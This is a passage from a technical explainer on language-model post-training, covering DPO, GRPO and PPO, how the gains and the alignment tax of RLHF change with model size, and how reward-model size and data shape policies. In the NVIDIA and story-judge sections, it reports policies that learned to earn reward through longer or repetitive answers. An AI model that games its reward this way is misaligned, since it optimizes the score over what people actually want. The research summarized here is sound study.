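Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the exact solution to avoid both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started by taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every reward function therefore corresponds to a best policy, and the policy's probabilities reveal the reward except for the unknown $Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

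$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This works for the two lists of career advice. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy raised the probability of the good list from 0.1 to 0.45 and lowered that of the dull one from 0.9 to 0.55. The expression in brackets is then $0.5\times(\log 4.51-\log 0.61)$, which equals 1, the original difference in reward. The probability implied by the policy that people will choose the good list is therefore $\sigma(1)=0.73$, the same as under a reward model with those scores.

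At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the expression is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. As with a reward model, the update is largest for pairs ranked in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

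DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on stored preference pairs. In its first tests, on models of up to 6B parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the only PPO model tested there did no better than a 2.8B base model with no feedback training.

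DPO's equivalence with RLHF is also exact only in theory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, derives it by optimizing over every possible policy, but no real network can represent them all. The equivalence also doesn't cover answers missing from the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The only comparison in the data favours the first answer over the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second answer's probability falls to zero, regardless of how the rest is split, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the loss. PPO cannot reach this policy because the KL penalty keeps the third answer's probability at zero.

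Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the example exaggerates the danger. But Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency in a small trained network with eight prompts and eight answers. Some answers were missing from the data, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely.

### GRPO: comparing answers with one another

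Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling and the reward model but drops the value model. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) because a value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. A value model is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token when the reward model usually scores only the last one.

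GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four lists of career advice score 1.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a list gets that list's advantage, and the policy update uses the same clipped formula as PPO. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the objective directly instead of from each token's reward.

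Dividing by the spread can give a difference that is only noise in the reward model as much weight as a real one. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, for example, would produce the same four advantages. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the policy's update.

GRPO saves memory, but Lambert notes that it often uses far more answers per prompt than other methods, since each advantage depends on the comparison within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. It made only one update per batch, so the new and old policies were still identical and the clipping had no effect. The training raised a 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later used GRPO for a much larger general model.

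### PPO and GRPO compared

In December 2024, Hou and colleagues trained the same 9B SFT model with both algorithms. They used 9B and 32B reward models and sampled 4 or 16 answers per prompt. Besides the two mathematics tests, they measured performance on GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Method | Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
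|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| GRPO | 9B | 4 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 32B | 4 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
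| GRPO | 9B | 16 | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 32B | 16 | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

The averages for PPO and GRPO never differ by more than 0.3 points, which is too little to prefer either. The clearest difference is on MMLU, where PPO fell slightly below the SFT model in all four settings, while GRPO did so in only one.

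PPO and GRPO differed more in their training runs than in their results. PPO's reward rose more steadily, while GRPO moved the policy much further from the SFT model and made its answers longer. Hou and colleagues had to stabilize GRPO by shrinking negative rewards, so that bad answers changed the policy less than good ones did.

Their PPO also differed from the standard version: it sampled several answers per prompt and normalized the rewards within each group, as GRPO does. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a value model still helps when PPO has those features, and on these benchmarks the value model made almost no difference. The table does not cover open-ended chat, where there is no answer key.

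### Choosing among the three

Researchers comparing DPO with PPO at first reached opposite conclusions. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as PPO or better. Xu and colleagues later found that PPO outperformed DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming, once they had tuned details such as the batch size.

Later experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from the source of the answers. PPO and GRPO train on answers that the current policy has just written, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the source from that of the algorithm by also running DPO on fresh answers, which a reward model or an automatic check sorted into pairs. The starting model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges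 answers to general requests, its score rose from 27.3 to 53.2 with ordinary DPO, to 75.2 with GRPO and to 83.1 with DPO on fresh answers. On 500 mathematics problems, ordinary DPO reached 53.7%, and all the methods with fresher answers, including GRPO, scored between 57% and 59%.

On the mathematics problems, DPO did just as well when the model that wrote the answers was updated only once every 100 training steps. This makes training easier to organize, because many answers can be written in parallel. But the new answers have to be judged, so this form of DPO brings back the reward model that the original method had removed.

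Small differences in the formula seem to matter less. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5B model, running each five times. None was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO came last among the preference methods at 1.5B, with 38.7% on GSM8K, and first at 7B, with 85.8%. At 1.5B, a form of GRPO beat DPO by nine points on GSM8K, but on MATH the five methods tested were within 0.6 points of one another.

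Li's results cover mathematics rather than human preferences, and they include no PPO scores and no GRPO scores for models above 1.5B. Part of the reversal came from formatting, because the strict scoring rejected correct answers in the wrong layout. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) covers all three algorithms on a broader set of tasks, including writing and role play. PPO scored highest on one 3B model and DPO on another, but no algorithm changed either model's average score by more than 0.15 points, so the training was too weak to show which is best.

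For a team with a fixed budget, improving the preference data may be a safer investment than switching from DPO to PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching to PPO added 2.5%. It recommends DPO to teams that already have good, varied comparisons. PPO makes more sense when the comparisons cover few kinds of answers and the team can afford four to eight times the training cost.

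## How the gains change with the size of the language model

The comparisons of PPO, GRPO and DPO mostly kept the policy at one size. Studies disagree on whether RLHF helps a 1B model or a 100B model more, often because they measure different things. Some report the finished model's quality, others report how much RLHF improved it, and others look for an alignment tax, a drop in performance on tests unrelated to the feedback.

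The model that scores higher after RLHF can easily be the one that gained less from it. Suppose RLHF raises a large model's score on a test from 70% to 73% and a small model's from 30% to 38%. The large model still scores much higher, but it gained only 3 points while the small model gained 8. The large model also had less room to improve. RLHF removed 10% of its errors and 11% of the small model's, so by that measure the two gained about equally.

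The gain also depends on whether researchers compare the RLHF model with the raw pretrained model, the pretrained model with a good prompt, or a model that has already been through SFT.

### What OpenAI's labellers preferred

In OpenAI's best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, to the 175B GPT-3, which was not. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made their models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They added that, at least for their customers' requests, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. These findings don't show whether a large model gains more from RLHF than a small one.

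Measuring the gain from RLHF requires comparing models of the same size. At 175B parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 without a special prompt 85% of the time. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with the best prompt they found, and 73% of the time against the 175B supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. So a good part of the 85% came from getting the model to treat a prompt as a request, which a well-chosen prompt or fine-tuning on example answers can also do.

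Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at the smaller sizes too. The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, except that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on these prompts. About 57% of the requests in OpenAI's data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, so these win rates mostly describe tasks with no single correct answer.

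### The alignment tax at OpenAI

Plain PPO caused an alignment tax in the smaller models as well as in the 175B model. The table shows the change in score, in points, from GPT-3 to the trained model of the same size. All the prompts included worked examples.

| Test | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
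| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| QuAC | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

Plain PPO lowered the 175B model's scores the most on all five tests and the 6B model's the least, so the drop did not grow steadily with size. Mixing in pretraining text, with the same setting as at 175B, removed most of the drop at the smaller sizes too.

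Results on other tests are more mixed. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, plain PPO raised the 175B model's accuracy from 61% to 71%. On WSC, which tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 80% to 65%. RTE has only 277 questions and WSC only 104, but the results still show that the size of the tax depends on which tests are included in the average.

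### The alignment bonus at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues tested RLHF on seven models from 13M to 52B parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. With no worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for the small models, severely in some cases, and raised it for the 13B and 52B models. With worked examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before RLHF. The researchers put the boundary between harm and benefit at roughly 10B parameters and warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

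Worked examples in a prompt show a model what kind of answer is expected, and RLHF seems to have taught the large models some of the same thing. If it had added knowledge, their scores should have risen with worked examples as well as without them. Bai and colleagues argued that a truly helpful model would do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them, and said their own models were still far from this.

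They suggested that large models can learn new behaviour without forgetting much, since earlier research had found that larger models forget less. They also ran RLHF on models already trained on code, and these got better at programming even though the feedback included none.

Three features of the experiment may have exaggerated the contrast between large and small models:

- Almost all the feedback concerned answers written by 52B models. Small models write different answers, so the reward model was judging them on less familiar ground.
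- Training was less stable for the smaller models, and the researchers cut some of the robustness runs short for this reason.
- The multiple-choice questions listed the options in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues called the resulting sudden jump in the curves "arguably misleading".

### Why one company found a tax and the other a bonus

These two results conflict, at least on HellaSwag, which both companies used. RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models, while plain PPO lowered the score of OpenAI's 175B model. The KL penalty cannot explain the difference, because Anthropic's was twenty times weaker than OpenAI's and so did less to keep the model near its starting point.

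SFT is a better candidate, since Anthropic skipped it. OpenAI's 175B model with SFT alone scored five points lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and also scored lower than the PPO model. Later evidence supports this. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model on mathematics and tested it on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

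SFT does not explain the drop in reading test scores, however. On SQuADv2, OpenAI's 1.3B model lost 12 points after SFT alone and its 175B model lost only 4, while the PPO models lost 11 and 18. Most of the loss at 175B therefore seems to have come from reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI trained the SFT models on the example answers for 16 passes and the models it used to start PPO for only two. But two passes should have done less harm than 16, so reinforcement learning probably caused more of the loss than these figures suggest.

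The format of the answers may explain part of that loss. OpenAI scored SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC by how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes "It was the age group from 25 to 44" is correct, but only three of its nine words match, so it gets about half marks. An assistant that has learned to answer in full sentences would therefore lose points even if it read as well as before. TriviaQA, the one test on which Anthropic's large models did not improve, also expects a short written answer. But the worked examples in OpenAI's prompts should have shown the model how brief to be, so format probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

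The evidence therefore supports only limited conclusions about model size. RLHF is likely to make a small model somewhat worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. A large model can avoid this loss, but not always. Skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or mixing in pretraining text may matter as much as size.

### Equal gains in preference

Anthropic also measured how much more its workers preferred the models after RLHF at each size. It used Elo scores, a chess rating in which the difference between two scores corresponds to a win rate. The starting models already had the built-in prompt, so the gain excludes the benefit of prompting, which OpenAI's 85% includes. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores before and after RLHF against model size and got two roughly parallel lines. Larger models scored higher before and after RLHF, but models of every size beat their starting versions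 about equally often.

They connected this to a regularity in the training itself. For much of each run, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$r(\pi)-r(\pi_0)\approx a\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

For small changes to the policy, it makes sense that the change in reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If the policy changes by $\delta$, its reward changes in proportion to $\delta$. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the original and changed policies are identical, so it grows in proportion to $\delta^2$.

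Policies of different sizes had roughly parallel curves when trained against the same 52B reward model, so the constant $a$ depended little on policy size. A larger policy started with a higher reward and kept about the same lead. Bai and colleagues suggested that developers could forecast a large model's results by training a small one to find the slope and measuring only the large one's starting reward. This would forecast the reward model's score, though, and high scores become less reliable as training goes on.

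### Shrinking gains on reasoning tests

Hou and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by keeping the reward model and training recipe fixed and varying only the policy, from 9B to about 200B parameters. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests (MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA) fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. With a 200B reward model, the gain also shrank as the policy grew.

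The percentages appear to be points on the tests. The 9B SFT model averaged 32.3 on these three tests, and PPO with the 32B reward model and four answers per prompt raised it to 36.8. Hou and colleagues called the trend "inverse scaling", but only the gain shrinks as the model grows. A 200B model that improves by 1.9 points can easily score higher than a 9B model that improves by 4.4.

The 200B model may have gained less because it had less room to improve. Before RLHF, the 9B model got about 68% of the answers wrong on average, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200B model would have had to start with about 71% of its answers correct. Hou and colleagues give no starting scores for the larger policies, so this can't be checked. But 71% would have been a very high average on these tests for an ordinary chat model in 2024,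 so lack of room probably explains only part of the decline.

Hou and colleagues suspect that the reward model contributes to the decline in gains. If it often misjudges answers, its mistakes add noise to training, and this may hurt a strong policy more than a weak one because the strong policy's remaining errors are harder to spot. A mismatch in size between the two models cannot be the whole reason, since a 200B reward model did not stop the decline. But a 200B reward model may still fail to recognize which of two solutions by a 200B policy contains a subtle mistake.

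The task also affects how capable the reward model has to be. In OpenAI's early experiments, policies trained with 6B reward models were as strong as those trained with larger ones. A small model can apparently learn which list of career advice people will like. Checking a solution to a competition problem requires more of the skill needed to solve it, so a small reward model is at more of a disadvantage there.

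The difference in tasks also explains most of the apparent contradiction with the 2022 results. The policy-size comparison by Hou and colleagues starts from SFT models and covers only questions with a correct answer. OpenAI's 85% starts from raw GPT-3 and measures preferences among answers to mostly open-ended requests. Anthropic's parallel lines are the closest comparison, since those models had already learned the built-in prompt, but the lines also measure preferences. A test score can't exceed 100%, whereas a model can keep winning comparisons with its earlier version, however good that version was. RLHF could therefore make a 200B assistant much more pleasant to use while adding only two points to its reasoning scores.

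### When a program checks the answer

Verifiable rewards remove the reward model's errors from the comparison. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used them to train seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They used the GRPO algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They repeated each setup three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems.

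They fitted the error rate $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters, after training on $D$ problems, with a power law:

$$L\propto D^{-k(N)},\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

The exponent $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns. It grows with model size up to a limit of $K_{\max}$, and reaches half that limit at $N_0$ parameters. In one fit for the base models, $K_{\max}$ is 0.163 and $N_0$ is 17B. The second column of the table shows the predicted effect of ten times as much data, calculated from these values. The third shows estimates of how far reinforcement learning could reduce the error with unlimited data, based on a more detailed formula that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30% of training.

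| Base model | Errors removed by ten times the data | Largest reachable drop in error | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5% | 7 points | 18% |
| 7B | 10% | 19 points | 34% |
| 14B | 16% | 25 points | 45% |
| 32B | 22% | 33 points | 54% |
| 72B | 26% | 31 points | 61% |

Here the gain grows steeply with model size at first, but hardly at all beyond 32B parameters. The 72B model is more efficient, but each of its training steps takes more computation. For the same total computation, the 32B model was ahead at first because it could take more steps.

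The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, but $K_{\max}$ was lower, at around 0.09. The 70B Llama model ended up solving about 50% of the problems, while the 72B Qwen model solved about 59%, so a model's size alone does not determine how much it will gain.

Between 9B and 32B, Tan and colleagues found that gains grew with model size, while Hou and colleagues found that they shrank, even though both groups measured improvement on questions with correct answers. The models' starting point doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because Tan and colleagues got the same pattern from Qwen's instruction-tuned versions, which had already been through post-training.

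The kind of reward is a more likely explanation. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets at least one right answer in only 34% of groups of eight, whereas one that solves it 40% of the time does so in 98% of them. Small models therefore waste much of their training on hard problems. A learned reward model can rank one wrong answer above another, which gives a weak policy something to learn from. For a strong policy, an automatic check is the better reward because it stays accurate, while a learned reward model may not. This would explain both trends, but it is a conjecture, because the two groups also used different models, algorithms and tests. Settling it would require training the same policies against both kinds of reward and reporting their scores before and after.

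Large models could also lose ability under verifiable rewards, which avoid the errors of an inaccurate reward model but don't protect abilities that the training leaves out. Tan and colleagues found that their mathematics training improved results on other mathematics tests but barely changed results on programming and science. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse, most noticeably the 14B ones.

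Bansal and colleagues found a third result when they pretrained a 1B and a 4B model from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards at several points along the way. The 4B model scored higher on MATH before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more than the 1B model. Differences in pretraining data, which can affect comparisons between published models, cannot explain this result. However, training both models on the same number of tokens left the 4B model relatively undertrained, with 12.5 tokens per parameter against 50 for the 1B model, and this may have limited its gain.

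Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the 1B model's pretraining changed the gain much more than quadrupling the parameters did. Bansal and colleagues also found that a starting model's chance of solving a problem at least once in several tries predicted its score after reinforcement learning well. Developers can measure this chance beforehand with little compute, and it probably predicts the result better than the parameter count does.

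## What larger reward models, more data and more compute add

Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model were limiting their largest policies. If so, a better reward model should produce a better assistant. Developers can improve a reward model by making it larger or training it on more comparisons. They can also use more compute for reinforcement learning, with more prompts or more answers to each one.

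### How size and data improve a reward model

In 2022 Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters, on its crowdworkers' comparisons. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both model size and the number of comparisons, so each doubling of either added about the same number of percentage points as the previous doubling. The trends were more consistent for models trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. On OpenAI's older summarization data, the results followed no simple trend.

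Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, found a similar regularity for a different kind of training. Their method, POLAR, gives the reward model a pretraining stage that needs no human labels. The model sees a prompt and a reference answer, and learns to score another answer from the same language model above an answer from a different one. A short second stage on human rankings then teaches it which differences people care about. For five models from 50M to 1B parameters, the loss $L$ fell with the parameter count $N$ as a power law:

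$$L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by 9%, and a similar formula gives a reduction of about 8% for ten times the compute. Both formulas fit closely, but the fits extend only to 1B parameters, and the loss measures how well a model distinguishes between language models rather than how well it predicts what people like.

For human preferences, the effect of size depends on what the reward model has to judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models from 1.5B to 72B on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. On tests with planted errors or off-topic answers, the loss fell as a power law at every size. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor more parameters helped. This seems to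 be partly because larger models were less influenced by long, elaborate answers, which some of the people and AI judges behind the tests still favoured.

### Whether a better reward model trains a better policy

OpenAI's policies had not improved with reward models larger than 6B, but Hou and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. In their comparison of PPO and GRPO, replacing the 9B reward model with a 32B one trained on the same data raised PPO's average on the four reasoning tests (all but MMLU) by 1.6 points with four answers per prompt and by 1.1 points with 16. On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results.

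They suspected that the larger model had overfitted noise in the preference data. The *WorldPM* results suggest that the larger model may instead have given less weight to length and so trained its policy to write plainer answers, which score lower with a judge that favours long ones. Correcting for style could help distinguish these explanations, because the larger model's policy should still look worse if the model had learned noise, while the correction should favour the larger model if the test was rewarding style.

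In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on 82,000 comparisons. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest. They then used each reward model to train the same 7B policy and measured the results on ArenaHard, where a strong language model judges answers to difficult requests. The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest after correction for length and formatting. The policy trained with the 7B reward model had learned to earn reward by writing longer answers, so its score depended heavily on whether the researchers applied the correction. Answer length stayed much steadier with the 72B reward model. Its policy also scored about 3% higher on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while programming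 scores differed by less than 1%.

This makes the style explanation for AlignBench more plausible, although Hou and colleagues reported no corrected scores. The larger reward model also needed less engineering. With the 7B model, training stayed stable for only 350 steps. The NVIDIA team extended this to 950 steps by averaging the loss over each answer before combining answers and by squeezing the rewards into a range from −1 to 1. With the 72B model, training was stable without these changes.

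Two narrower studies also found that larger reward models produce better policies. In *CodeScaler* (2026), reward models for programming with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters produced policies that averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding benchmarks. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes a 7B vision-language model that learned when to use tools such as image cropping. Its score on V\*, a test of finding small details in pictures, rose from 69.1 before training to 80.1 with a 7B reward model, 85.9 with 14B, 88.0 with 32B and 90.1 with 72B. Most of the gain was reached with the 14B reward model, but the largest, about ten times the policy's size, still gave the best score.

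Results for ready-made reward models are less impressive. Dou and colleagues trained four policies against two existing series of reward models, one with 7B and 20B versions and the other with 8B and 27B versions. Averaged over the eight comparisons, roughly tripling the size added only half a point on 20 benchmarks, and in one case it lowered the score. The way they trained a reward model mattered more, as their results with an 8B policy show:

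| Reward model training | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings, with a reference answer to compare against | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR method | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The policy scored 56.5 before reinforcement learning. A 1.8B reward model with the full method trained a better policy than an ordinary 7B reward model did. Part of the gain came from seeing a good answer to each prompt, which someone has to supply.

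### Why the most accurate judge can train a worse policy

The 1.8B and 7B POLAR reward models scored about the same on tests of preference accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7 when trained with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. *CodeScaler* reports a case where the reward model with the lower benchmark score produced the better policy. SkyworkRM-8B, a general reward model, scored 81.5 on RM-Bench, and the policy trained with it scored 29.3. AceCodeRM-7B, a programming reward model, scored 72.2, and its policy scored 33.2. RM-Bench also covers chat and safety, so a specialized model can score lower overall and still evaluate code more accurately.

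In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested and used their judges on the same kind of task, short stories, so a mismatch between tasks can't explain their results. They first trained a 32B reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs and trained judges from 0.6B to 14B on those labels. At every size, judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a letter.

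The researchers next used the judges to train policies from 0.6B to 8B, with DPO on freshly written stories. They rated the policies in Elo points by having the reference judge compare the stories. Despite their lower accuracy, the answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
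| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The intervals cover only the noise in those comparisons, not any variation between repeated training runs.

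Two judges with the same accuracy can push a policy in different directions if they misjudge different pairs. The pairs also change during training as the policy writes new stories, whereas the accuracy test uses a fixed set written by people. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned to imitate correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded for a correct verdict even when the reasoning behind it was poor.

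It is doubtful that people would see the same advantage. The reference judge is itself an answer-only model from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen3, so it may have similar preferences to the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only story in 42, about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line, and the reference judge still rated them highly.

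The researchers also saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%. This was a single experiment with the same reference judge, but it agrees with what Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the top scorer did not always lead to the best policy.

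Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was larger than the policy. For a 4B policy with answer-only judges, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1467 with a 4B judge to 1513 with 8B and 1630 with 14B. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8B one slightly outperformed the 14B one. These gains on an open-ended task seem to contradict the AlignBench result, possibly because the reference judge both labelled the training pairs and rated the final stories. A larger judge could therefore do better just by copying the reference judge more closely, whereas labels from many people who disagree don't provide a single set of preferences to copy.

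### More comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the most a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best of $m$ random answers exceeds the average by about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and in this simplified model it gives no information about any others. No method can therefore gain more than it would by always picking the best of those answers, so the largest possible gain grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

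To test this, they used a 70B reward model in place of human judges and trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the largest gain in quality, as measured by the 70B model. The formula fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, at 0.990.

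The practical meaning is much the same either way. Under the square-root formula, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds 87% as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires ten times as many new labels. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, although the fit was looser. They have not yet tested it with human judges.

Every prompt in that experiment had 300 comparisons, so more data always meant more prompts. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics problems to test whether adding prompts helps more than adding answers per prompt. For example, a set of 55,000 solutions could contain five solutions to every problem or 40 solutions to one-eighth of the problems. For the same amount of data, reward models trained on more problems were better at picking a correct solution. The advantage was larger when they chose among 64 solutions than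 among four.

In work by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the source of the votes apparently mattered more than the range of topics. Their 7B reward model scored 84.4 on RewardBench when trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 83.3.

Cheap data of this kind can also prepare a model for training on a smaller set of careful human labels, and the Alibaba team found that it helped most when those labels were scarce. The benefit may not last. NVIDIA's researchers trained two reward models on the company's own comparisons, one starting from the 72B *WorldPM* model and the other from an ordinary 72B assistant. The *WorldPM* version led early on, but the other finished slightly ahead. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* uses no labels and instead trains reward models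 on the beginnings and continuations of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text raised average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by up to 7.7 points.

### More prompts and more answers during training

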